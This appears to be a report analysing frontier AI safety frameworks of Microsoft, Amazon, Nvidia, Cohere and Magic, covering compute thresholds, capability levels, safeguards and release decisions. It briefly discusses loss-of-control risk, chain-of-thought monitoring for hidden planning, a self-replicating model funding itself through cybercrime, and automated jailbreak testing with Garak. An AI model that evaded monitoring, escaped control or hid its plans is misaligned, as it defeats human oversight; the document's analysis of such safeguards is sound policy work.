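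### How a Microsoft model comes into scope

The current version of Microsoft's framework, from February 2026, covers models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act, California's TFAIA or New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. These laws rely heavily on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶.

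Microsoft's framework also covers models that the company has substantially fine-tuned, whether the base model was its own or another company's. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and it counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation another company used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

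The one-third threshold allows a lot of additional training. If a base model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, Microsoft could add almost 2 × 10²⁵ more before this rule applied. That is nearly twice the amount at which the EU presumes a new model is risky. Teaching a model a narrow skill, such as answering questions about viruses, can take far less.

### The screening

Every model in scope goes through what Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment. At this stage, nobody has to ask the model about weapons. Microsoft runs benchmarks for six general abilities:

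- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- planning, tool use and working autonomously
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft treats these as precursors of dangerous abilities. A model that reasons badly about chemistry in general is unlikely to be much help with a chemical weapon, so the company can skip an expensive investigation if the result is weak. Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training (the long first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of data), after pre-training, after the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and before release. It then repeats the screening at least every six months, because better tools and further training can make a released model more capable.

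Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every strong model passes can't reveal a jump in ability. It therefore has to keep replacing its benchmarks as models improve. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo in December, it listed five models that scored above 70% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, so Microsoft could hardly use that test any more.

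A general screening can miss a model that is dangerous in only one field. Extra training in virology, for example, might make a model dangerous in that field while its software engineering and spatial reasoning remain ordinary. Microsoft seems aware of the problem, since it plans to test more directly for dangerous abilities as the evaluations mature, but it announced the same plan in almost the same words in February 2025.

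It is also unclear what result a model needs to move on to the next stage. Microsoft investigates any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" but no longer defines the phrase. The first version defined it as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one of the six abilities, or better performance than theirs in most of the six. A Microsoft model that only equalled the best on the market would have avoided further investigation, although it would count as frontier under the Seoul commitments. Dropping the definition may therefore have been an improvement, but Microsoft has not replaced it.

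### The deeper assessment and its four levels

If the screening raises concern, Microsoft investigates the dangerous abilities directly. Evaluators attack the model with difficult requests, measure its performance, and record their methods, assumptions and any doubts about the results. They must also try hard to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They might fine-tune it for the task, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. Microsoft wants this effort to reflect the resources of the attackers it is worried about. A criminal group could spend months getting the most out of a model, so evaluators would learn little about the risk from an afternoon of simple questions.

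Outside experts may test the model or review tests that Microsoft has already run. Microsoft employees who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve them. Reviewing is much weaker than testing, because a reviewer who sees only Microsoft's results can't find out what the model would have done with a better prompt.

The evaluators may then consider factors outside the model, including how much the model adds to the tools people already have. Finally, they rate the model on each dangerous ability, before accounting for any safeguards.

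| Ability | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Doesn't answer, or gives only public information | Some help for a PhD-level expert developing a known threat | Meaningful help for such an expert with a novel threat, or for someone with a technical education with a known one | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or far lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |
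| Offensive cyber operations | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Helps a low-skilled attacker with phishing and similar attacks by partly automating the planning | Meaningful help for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Meaningful help for a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new and effective strategies for experts against hardened targets |
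| Advanced autonomy | A few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour | Tasks worth a few hours of human work, with human help when something goes wrong | A range of tasks worth several days of work, including recovery from complex errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Full automation of AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules. High and critical ratings both require further review and safeguards.

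The autonomy levels are the easiest for an outsider to check, because researchers can measure how long a task takes a person. The levels for CBRN weapons depend on the difference between "some assistance" and "meaningful uplift", and Microsoft doesn't explain where one ends and the other begins.

Another problem with the low level for CBRN weapons is that it includes a model that doesn't respond to questions about such weapons. Refusing is a safeguard, and the rating is supposed to come before safeguards are applied. A model that knows a lot about nerve agents but declines to discuss them could therefore be rated low. Good elicitation should prevent this, for example by using fine-tuning to remove the refusals, so the rating's reliability depends on how well the evaluators elicit the model's capabilities.

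### Safeguards and the decision to release

Microsoft's security requirements rise with a model's rating. For a model rated high, it must protect the weights against insiders and most cybercrime groups, for instance by encrypting them, restricting access and having experts try to steal them. For a model rated critical, it promises its highest level of security but concedes that the methods still need work. They would probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how much data can leave the network. Such limits can be effective because a large model's weights are a huge file, and slowing the connection gives the company more time to notice a theft.

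The measures against misuse include training the model to refuse, monitoring for abuse and releasing it to trusted users first. Microsoft then tests the model again, and the rating must fall to low or medium.

The last step is a recommendation to the executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates. It must make the case that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. The executives make the final decision and must also judge whether the staff made an honest attempt to find the limits of what the model can do. This requirement is useful because a careless test can make almost any model look safe. No outsider has to approve the release, though the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

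These requirements add to Microsoft's general rules for AI. The company's Responsible AI Standard, whose second version dates from 2022, sets out how product teams should assess and limit harms such as unfair treatment or unreliable answers. Its Office of Responsible AI oversees those rules and reviews sensitive uses before release. A small Phi model outside the scope of the frontier framework still has to meet the general rules. Microsoft calls this arrangement "targeted and proportional", and it is sensible for a company with many small models. But the general rules mostly address harms that depend on how and where people use a product, and it isn't clear that they would identify the risk from a small model with unusually strong chemistry capabilities.

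### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft did not change the thresholds for its three original capabilities. This is to its credit, since models became much more capable during the year and a company might have been tempted to raise the thresholds. Most of the changes were to scope, timetable and reporting.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in scope | Models that Microsoft expected or wanted to have frontier capabilities; any model with more than 10²⁶ operations of pre-training | Models under frontier AI laws; substantial fine-tunes |
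| "Frontier capabilities" | Defined | Not defined |
| Abilities tracked | Three | Five, of which two have no thresholds |
| Screening | During and after pre-training, and before release | The same, and also after post-training |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change to the model's risk |
| Outside evaluators | "As appropriate" | Independent staff decide; Microsoft discloses their role "where applicable" |
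| Serious incidents | Channels for reporting; fixes as appropriate | Also investigations, reports to regulators and reviews afterwards |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months; Microsoft publishes material changes within 30 days |
| Pause if safeguards fail | Yes | Yes |

The new scope is probably wider for large models, since the EU's figure is a tenth of Microsoft's old one. It is also easier to check, because outsiders can read a law but can't know what Microsoft expects of a model in training. But Microsoft gave up the rule that covered any model it was trying to push to the frontier, however little computation that took. That rule would have become more useful as training grew more efficient and models needed less computation to reach a given level of ability. Microsoft has also tied its framework to decisions made by legislators. If they relaxed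 these laws, the framework would cover fewer of Microsoft's models, even if the company didn't revise it.

The two new abilities are loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, and harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test models for both and what risk to accept. It has therefore promised to track these abilities without explaining what would count as high. Microsoft is honest about a hard problem, but its framework sets no threshold for either ability that the company could breach. As with xAI, the new topics follow the EU Code of Practice.

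The clearest weakening is in how often Microsoft must repeat the deeper assessment. The first version required it at least every six months. The current version requires it only after a material change, such as significant fine-tuning or a new option for customers to fine-tune the model. This can save effort on unchanged models, but evaluators also get better at drawing out a model's abilities, and they may later find an old model more dangerous than they first thought. The six-monthly screening might catch this, but only if the improvement shows in general benchmarks.

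Microsoft lists its main changes in a log, which xAI has never done, but the entries are not always informative. In the entry on the deeper assessment, Microsoft describes "adjusting the cadence" to match emerging industry standards, and readers have to compare the two versions to learn that it removed the six-month minimum. Microsoft also didn't specifically log that it removed the definition of frontier capabilities, or that it deleted a reference to monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The loss is small because that monitoring was only an example of what the company might do, but it is one of the few ways to notice a model planning something that its final answer doesn't reveal.

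### Amazon's three thresholds

Amazon's framework is shorter and simpler. Amazon sets one "critical capability threshold" in each of three areas:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** the model would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate developing and exploiting them.
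- **Automated AI research:** the model could take over from human researchers completely and, without them, design, build and deploy new frontier models that pose severe risks.

In the first two areas, the model also has to provide "material uplift" beyond research and tools that are already public.

Amazon's thresholds describe models that are already very dangerous. The one for AI research resembles Microsoft's critical level for autonomy, and Amazon has no equivalent of Microsoft's high level. This difference matters for a model like Ergo. At its launch, Amazon said that engineers could give Ergo a design document and get back a working feature, and that it had solved 65.4% of the software engineering tasks in an internal test. Evaluators using Microsoft's scale would have to decide whether such a model could do several days of human work without help, and the answer might be close. Amazon's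 threshold would only require them to decide whether it could replace the company's researchers altogether, which they could much more easily rule out.

Amazon's framework covers "frontier models" that the company develops itself, but doesn't define the term. Amazon has, however, called Ergo a frontier open-weight model. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that a senior Amazon executive also told the launch audience that Ergo was close to the latest closed models and ahead of the best ones from a few months earlier. These statements would make it hard for Amazon to argue that its framework doesn't apply to Ergo.

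### How Amazon tests a model and decides on release

Amazon evaluates its frontier models during training, before release, and before any major update that could make them meaningfully more capable. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the outer limits of what the model can do in the three areas, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether the company's protections are good enough. Amazon has no general screening.

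This order avoids a weakness of xAI's draft, which left open whether xAI would test Grok with its safeguards switched on. Amazon's framework is much less detailed than Microsoft's about how hard evaluators must try. It lists their methods (benchmarks, attacks by experts and uplift studies) and acknowledges that a single evaluation is rarely enough, but it doesn't require all three for every model.

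If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon won't deploy it until it has "appropriate safeguards". These can include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to behave safely, filtering requests and answers, and making it harder for customers to undo the model's safety training. Amazon also promises to secure the weights, but unlike Microsoft it doesn't specify what kind of attacker the security has to withstand.

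Filters and weight security can't protect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so Amazon would have to rely on safety training. But anyone with the weights can keep trying to reverse that training for as long as they like. Gillin reports that Ergo's licence lets people fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy. It is hard to see how Amazon could find its safeguards adequate if an open-weight model crossed a threshold, so for these models the framework depends almost entirely on whether the maximal capability evaluation is right.

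At Amazon, evaluators must report any result above a threshold to the senior vice-president responsible for the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the planned safeguards and make a "go/no-go decision". The senior vice-president knows the model well and can order changes quickly, but probably also wants to launch it. At Microsoft, executives responsible for AI governance make the decision, and they should have less at stake in any one launch.

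Amazon promises to publish information about the evaluation when it launches a frontier model. This is one of the most useful commitments in the document because it gives outsiders something to check.

No revision of the framework is known. Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year, so a review was due by February 2026, but a review that led to no changes would satisfy the promise. In October 2025, Amazon submitted a set of answers about its practices, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which still referred readers to the safety framework's appendix on security. Krishna and colleagues were still testing a model under the safety framework in January 2026. If Amazon has responded to the new rules that prompted Microsoft's revision, it may have done so in another document.

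### A novice who gets partway

A made-up example shows how differently the two procedures can treat the same model. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps. In an uplift study, novices with only the internet complete two steps on average, novices who also have the new model complete six, and nobody completes all ten.

The main danger at Microsoft is that nobody runs this study. If a model is too small for the laws to cover, or if its general benchmark scores are unremarkable, the framework does not require Microsoft to assess weapons risks. A model trained mostly on biology could therefore go unassessed.

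If Microsoft runs the study, the result should cause concern. Low-skilled people appear only in the critical level for CBRN weapons, which a model reaches if it "significantly lowers the barriers" to developing and delivering a known weapon. Evaluators could disagree about whether going from two steps to six meets that description, since nobody completed the last four. An evaluator who thought it didn't would then have to consider the high level, which concerns people with a technical education. Such people would probably get further than the novices, so a high rating is quite likely. But no level describes a model that gives a novice a little help, so evaluators would have to decide for themselves how to rate a weaker result.

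Microsoft's baseline counts existing tools, so it moves as new ones are released. If an open-weight model already on the market also gets novices to the sixth step, the new model adds almost nothing, and Microsoft could give it a lower rating. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the same result would still count as four extra steps.

If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft has to add safeguards and test again. If the model then refuses the dangerous requests and the novices are back to completing about two steps, the executives can approve it.

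Amazon is more likely to discover the problem, because it tests every frontier model for help with CBRN weapons. But it might use benchmarks and expert attacks instead of an uplift study, and these are worse at showing how far a real novice would get. Even if Amazon discovered the problem, it wouldn't have to do much. Its threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and nobody in the study produced one. The model is below the threshold, so the evaluators don't have to report it to senior leaders, and the rule against deployment doesn't apply.

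Amazon's evaluators would still have to use some judgement. No responsible company would have volunteers build a working weapon, so a real study covers only some of the steps, or harmless substitutes for them. The evaluators then have to infer whether people who succeed at those could manage the rest. A cautious evaluator might decide that six steps are close enough. Amazon doesn't tell evaluators to leave a margin for error, and its framework has no lower level to serve as a warning.

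The model would probably have some protection, because Amazon uses filters and refusal training anyway. One line in the governance section suggests that every frontier model needs safeguards: "Models may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied." But elsewhere Amazon requires safeguards only for models that reach a threshold, and it doesn't explain which rule takes precedence.

Microsoft's scale handles this case better once the model is under investigation, because a company should act before a novice can finish the weapon. Amazon's framework is better at ensuring that the model is investigated in the first place. A framework that combined Amazon's direct tests with Microsoft's levels would be stronger than either, and it wouldn't need to be much longer.

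### What is binding and what executives decide

Both companies make a few firm promises. Microsoft has to screen the models in scope at set points, rate those it investigates, and bring any high or critical rating down to medium or below before release. Amazon has to evaluate its frontier models before deployment and withhold any that reach a threshold until appropriate safeguards are in place. Either company would clearly break its framework by releasing a model without running the tests.

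It would be much harder to show that a company had reached the wrong conclusion. Microsoft's staff decide whether uplift is "meaningful", and Amazon's decide whether it is "material". Amazon's leaders also decide whether safeguards are "appropriate". The framework gives one example, that malicious actors can't reliably get the model to use its dangerous ability, but sets no maximum failure rate. Microsoft's executives have a somewhat clearer standard, because they can compare the model with the description of the medium level.

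The companies need some discretion because nobody can list in advance every way a model might help an attacker, and a fixed score can be a poor guide, as xAI's limit on lying was. But they could limit that discretion, for example by publishing what result in an uplift study they would normally treat as meaningful and explaining any exception.

### Whether either company would stop training

Microsoft has promised to stop training a model if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. Both versions of its framework state that in that case it "will pause development and deployment" until its safeguards catch up. Screening during pre-training also gives the company a chance to notice a problem before the model is finished. The promise doesn't specify who decides that a risk is beyond mitigation, or how quickly. Even so, continuing to train a model that Microsoft itself had found too dangerous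 would clearly breach the promise.

Amazon's framework does not commit the company to halting development. Amazon tests models during training, but a bad result only prevents deployment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in both companies' frameworks, but conditions for halting development only in Microsoft's. Amazon's omission is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks within their thresholds.

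Amazon has kept to a similar position in public. In September 2026, during a wider argument about the pace of AI development, it said companies should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but did not call for a slowdown, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

There are reasonable arguments for concentrating on release. Further training may be how Amazon makes a model safer, and outsiders can't use an unreleased model to make a weapon unless they steal its weights, which become more valuable as training goes on. These arguments are weakest for Amazon's third threshold, which covers a model that can replace AI researchers. Such a model is most useful inside the company that built it, where it could speed up work on still more dangerous models. Amazon doesn't define deployment, and several of its rules refer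 only to public release. Read narrowly, the framework would let Amazon keep training such a model and use it internally.

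## What Nvidia, Cohere, Magic and Mistral published

Microsoft and Amazon base their thresholds on what a person could do with a model's help. Nvidia instead rates the risk of every AI product it makes, and Cohere checks that each new model is no worse than the last. Magic promised to write its detailed rules once its models reached a certain score on a coding test. Mistral has no public framework.

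### How Nvidia scores risk

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains how Nvidia would apply its existing process for assessing AI products to a frontier model. Those products range from software for automated vehicles to language models. The current version applies from August 2025.

Nvidia first puts each product into one of five model risk (MR) categories. Staff rate its intended use, its abilities and how independently it acts, and the highest of the three ratings determines the category.

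| Category | Examples of use | Examples of ability | Independence | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment | Object detection, translation | Only answers requests | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, image synthesis | Agent with predictable behaviour | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Agent with variable behaviour | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
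| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct abilities | Autonomous agent under human oversight | Detailed assessment; head of the business unit approves |
| MR5 | – | Many undefined abilities | Autonomous agent that acts without the user's approval | Detailed assessment; an independent committee approves |

A program that counts the stock on a shop's shelves would normally be in MR1. If it could also act on what it saw without anyone's approval, it would move to MR5, even though its use and other abilities were harmless.

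Any frontier model belongs in Nvidia's MR5 category, because nobody can list everything it might be able to do. Nvidia cites its own AI ethics committee as an example of an "independent committee", so it may be independent of the product team but not of the company.

Nvidia can lower a product's category by restricting its use, but not by adding ordinary safeguards. If Nvidia tests an MR5 model for one well-defined purpose and then technically limits it to that purpose, the model can drop to MR4, and a business manager, rather than the committee, can approve it. This makes sense for models Nvidia runs itself, but much less for the open-weight models it gives away, because users can often remove such limits from their own copies.

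### One score worked through

In the detailed assessment, staff score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other factors gets 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for hazards that last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict. Scores can therefore range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

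Nvidia's own example is a model that produces disinformation in response to a malicious prompt. It scores 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards. The 49 must be a slip, since no combination of the permitted values produces it. The nearest possible score is 48, which a hazard gets if it is highly probable (4), permanent (2), instantaneous (2), hidden (2) and uniform in how it occurs (1):

4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48

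Nvidia then applies three safeguards. It blocks toxic prompts to make the hazard less frequent, limits how quickly users can send requests to slow its onset, and adds an invisible watermark to make the output easier to detect. If these reduce frequency to 1, speed of onset to 0.5 and detectability to 1, the result is:

1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5

These safeguards can only bring the score down from 48 to 5 if the frequency falls from its highest value to its lowest. The prompt filter would have to make a highly probable problem very improbable, and Nvidia gives no test result suggesting that it could. The example is only a template, but a product team could easily be just as optimistic when filling it in.

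A worse problem is that the formula leaves out how many people a hazard would harm. Nvidia measures severity only by how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it starts. If a chatbot's insults to its users are frequent (4), brief (0.5), immediate (2), obvious (0.5) and random (2), the hazard scores 4 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25. A model that might, with very low probability, help someone release a deadly pathogen can score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. Nvidia explains that the exact numbers matter less than comparisons between models and types of risk, but the formula wrongly ranks the insults above the pathogen.

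Nvidia's hazard score does not trigger any required action. The company sets no maximum for the risk that remains after safeguards, so the score is only information for whoever has to approve the product.

### What would stop an Nvidia model

A committee could refuse to approve an MR5 model. Nvidia also writes that it has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and that its risk teams have the authority to intervene in launches. As a last resort, it could withdraw or delete a model, though withdrawing an open-weight model wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. Nvidia doesn't specify what result would lead to any of these steps. METR counts it among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but quotes only the sentence about pausing, which contains no condition.

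Nvidia is concerned with four hazards from frontier models: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. It names one benchmark for knowledge that could help with weapons, but concedes that few public tests measure frontier risks directly and that it might have to adapt others. It suggests, for instance, that MoleculeNet, a chemistry benchmark, could show whether a model can generate toxic compounds. Before releasing its models, Nvidia also runs Garak, an open-source program that automatically tries known attacks on a language model. Running Garak is good practice, but it mostly measures how easily a user can get past a model's defences, so Nvidia would still need other tests to find out how much an attacker could learn from the model afterwards.

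### Whether Nemotron counts as a frontier model

According to Simkin and colleagues, Nvidia was not developing any frontier models. Nvidia's definition of a frontier model is one that "exceeds" the most advanced existing models, whereas the Seoul definition also includes models that match them.

Nvidia has used the word "frontier" more freely in its marketing. It promised "frontier-level intelligence" from Nemotron 3 Ultra and called the model "frontier-scale" in the model card published with it in June (Nvidia, 2026). *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked the model above every other open-weight model from an American developer but below two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Nemotron 3 Ultra is therefore not a frontier model by Nvidia's strict definition, and probably not by the Seoul one.

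Nemotron 3 Ultra should arguably still have been in MR5. That category covers models with a wide variety of undefined abilities, which fairly describes any large general-purpose language model, whatever its rank. Text generation also appears under MR2, but the highest rating is supposed to decide. Nvidia says it records the data from its risk evaluations in its model cards, but no published MR category or hazard scores for Nemotron 3 Ultra are known.

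The claim that Nvidia has no frontier model in development may also be out of date. Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents* describes a plan for Nvidia and a coalition of AI laboratories to develop an "open frontier model", train it on Nvidia's cloud and base Nemotron 4 on it. Nvidia needs to update the framework unless it is using "frontier" here in a different sense from the framework's.

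### Cohere: risks to business customers

Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) focuses on two things its business customers need, a model that doesn't produce harmful output and a system that attackers can't break into. Cohere (2025) announced the framework on 11 February, though it was probably online a few days earlier.

Cohere doesn't define a frontier model or limit the framework to one. It divides the risks from its models into malicious use and harmful output in ordinary use, and rates four examples in the settings where its customers work:

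| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A model summarises job applications unfairly | High | High |
| Insecure code | A model writes code with a security flaw for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual exploitation | A user gets a writing assistant to produce abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user gets a model to write code for a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

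The two low ratings rest on the assumption that employers control what their staff do with company software. This is plausible for a bank's internal assistant. But many customers run Cohere's models on their own computers, where Cohere can't see their data. Cohere makes these customers responsible for monitoring, so it has little way to check whether misuse is as rare as it assumes.

### Cohere's case against catastrophic-risk thresholds

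Cohere deliberately left out thresholds for catastrophic risks. It prefers to judge models by risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and it considers research on more speculative risks too immature to rely on. It argues that studies of biological risk looked at whether a model gives people information but not at other steps, such as obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, and that they did not systematically compare models with other sources such as the internet.

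These were reasonable criticisms of some early studies, since someone who can recite a laboratory procedure may still be unable to carry it out. But an uplift study with an internet-only control group provides the comparison Cohere wanted, and other developers were already running such studies. METR cites Anthropic's trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also quotes OpenAI's judgement that its deep research system, without safeguards, was close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Cohere could have run an uplift study on its own models, even if it expected a reassuring result. Poor evidence about a risk is a reason to investigate it further, and Cohere had promised at Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks.

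In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored Cohere's framework at 8%, the lowest of the twelve it assessed. SaferAI was looking for plans against catastrophic risks, and its criteria came largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a framework about hiring decisions and insecure code was bound to do badly. Cohere is not known to have responded to the score, but its framework gives reasons for leaving out catastrophic risks. Those reasons explain its choice of subject better than they explain its rule for releasing a model.

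### When Cohere releases a model

Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" compared with the versions it has already released, a rule it calls its "bright line". The rule has some merit for a company that sells updates to existing customers, since it should keep Cohere from unknowingly releasing a model that is more biased or easier to attack than earlier ones.

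Cohere's rule hardly works as a limit on dangerous abilities. Becoming better at chemistry counts as an improvement, so the rule gives Cohere no reason to hold a model back, even if it could now help make a chemical weapon. The earlier model is also an arbitrary standard, because Cohere never shows that it was safe enough. If each version is slightly but not significantly worse than the last, the decline could add up over several releases.

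The staff who build the models run the final evaluation, and the chief scientist makes the decision on behalf of the chief executive. Outsiders are more involved in security, where an independent firm tries to break into the model and its software before major releases. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology also commented on the framework.

Little published evidence shows how Cohere has applied the framework to later Command models. Cohere writes that it publishes results for new versions on benchmarks such as BOLD, which tests for biased text, but these don't measure the risk of severe misuse. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that Cohere reported tests for toxicity and bias but none for severe risks such as CBRN weapons or child safety. The study relied on Cohere's documentation from 2024,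 so it describes the company's practice before the framework. Cohere has since promised to test for sexual content involving children, but its framework doesn't require it to test whether models can help with CBRN weapons.

Cohere's customers have also changed in ways that the four examples don't cover. In June 2025, Cohere (2025) cited the framework when it announced a partnership to supply AI to allied governments, including for defence and intelligence work. Cohere now advertises Command A+, its most powerful language model, as "available open-source". Anyone can run an open-source model, including people with no employer to supervise them. Cohere wrote that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, so by its own method it should assess an open release separately.

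### Magic's trigger

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* covers dangers that the company did not think its models posed yet. The passages METR quotes list four: cyberattacks, automated AI research, help with biological weapons, and a model that copies itself and uses cybercrime to pay for its own computers.

Some of Magic's descriptions of dangerous models are unusually concrete. One sign of danger would be a model making it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Another would be a model giving a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. These descriptions are easier to debate than Microsoft's "meaningful uplift", but Magic called them illustrative and had not yet written the tests that would show whether a model met them.

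Under its policy, Magic would measure its models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and on private coding tests. If a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic would have to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before developing the model much further or releasing it publicly. If the tests weren't ready in time, the policy said the company "will halt further model development" until they were. If a test showed that a model had crossed a "red line", Magic could also have to pause development until it had contained the danger.

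The engineers would have to tell Magic's leaders and board immediately if a model exceeded the limit. A staff member would also report to the board every quarter on the models' scores and progress with the policy. The board could raise the threshold if public evidence showed that models above it were safe, but it would need advice from outside experts in security and AI safety.

This was a sensible arrangement for a small company. A coding test takes few resources to run, and good coding is a plausible early sign that a model could help with cyberattacks or AI research. Coding is a much poorer guide to a model's abilities in biology, but the trigger would have led Magic to write biology tests too. Unlike Amazon, Magic also committed to stopping development, and it tied that commitment to a numerical threshold.

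No public release has tested Magic's policy. LLM Reference, a catalogue of AI models, listed nothing newer than LTM-2-mini, from August 2024, when it updated its page on Magic on 1 December 2026. It describes that model as a research prototype that Magic never released to the public. The Decoder reported in August 2024 that Magic was already working on a larger version and had just raised $320 million.

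The trigger depends on training, though, so a model that Magic never released could have set it off. Any competitive model today would easily set it off. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* lists a top score of 90.52% in September 2026, and the firm has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so high. If Magic had trained a model that scored above 50%, it should have expanded its policy, but METR listed no revision by December 2025. Perhaps none of its models had scored that high, or one had and Magic did not follow its own rule. Magic's board should know from its quarterly reports, but the policy doesn't require the company to publish its scores.

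### Mistral, IBM and Inflection

In December 2025, METR listed Mistral as having no safety framework, and none is known to have appeared since. Outsiders therefore have no stated rule to check its later models against.

Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists Mistral as a signatory of the EU Code. The Code's safety chapter requires developers of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. If Mistral has trained such a model, European officials may have read its framework. That would be a check on the company, but Mistral promised at Seoul to publish its framework.

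IBM signed the same Code, so it could be in a similar position if it trains a model that large. Neither IBM nor Inflection is known to have tested a later model under a safety framework.

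## What Amazon and Microsoft found when they tested their own models

Amazon has published test results for two of its models under its safety framework and concluded that both were safe to release. Microsoft is not known to have published such results for any of its models. Amazon's evidence is fairly convincing on automated AI research, where both models were far below the threshold. It is weaker on biological weapons, where the first model answered most of the questions that experts thought it should refuse.

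### The two Nova models

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of what was then Amazon's most capable model. Six months later, in January 2026, Krishna and colleagues reported on Nova 2.0 Lite, a cheaper reasoning model. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends it for jobs such as customer support and document processing. Amazon employees wrote both reports.

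In each of the three risk areas in its framework, Amazon ran automated benchmarks and then had people work with the model or examine its output. Amazon wrote in its Hiroshima answers that it works with specialised firms and academics on CBRN risks, and for the Nova models the firm was Nemesys Insights. METR reviewed the results on automated AI research, but Amazon names no outside reviewer for the cyberattack results.

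Amazon compared both models with Nova Pro, an earlier one. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | The same for chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the correction for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34 | 48 | 49 |
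| BioLP-Bench | Find and explain such a mistake without being given options | 10–11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve practical problems in virology | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench, unguided | Break into a system and find a hidden text | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, guided | The same, with the challenge split into steps | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A high score shows that a model knows facts related to weapons, although the benchmark's developers removed the most sensitive material. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test abilities closer to what a novice would need from a model, because novices often can't work out why an experiment failed. Nova Premier improved much more on these two than on WMDP.

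Amazon did not publish what score on any of these tests would have been too high. It noted that Premier's WMDP scores were within the range typical of leading models, which it gave as 40–90%. Almost any competent model would be in that range. The comparison suggests that Premier adds little to what other models already offer, which matters under Amazon's moving baseline. It does not rule out that all of those models are dangerous.

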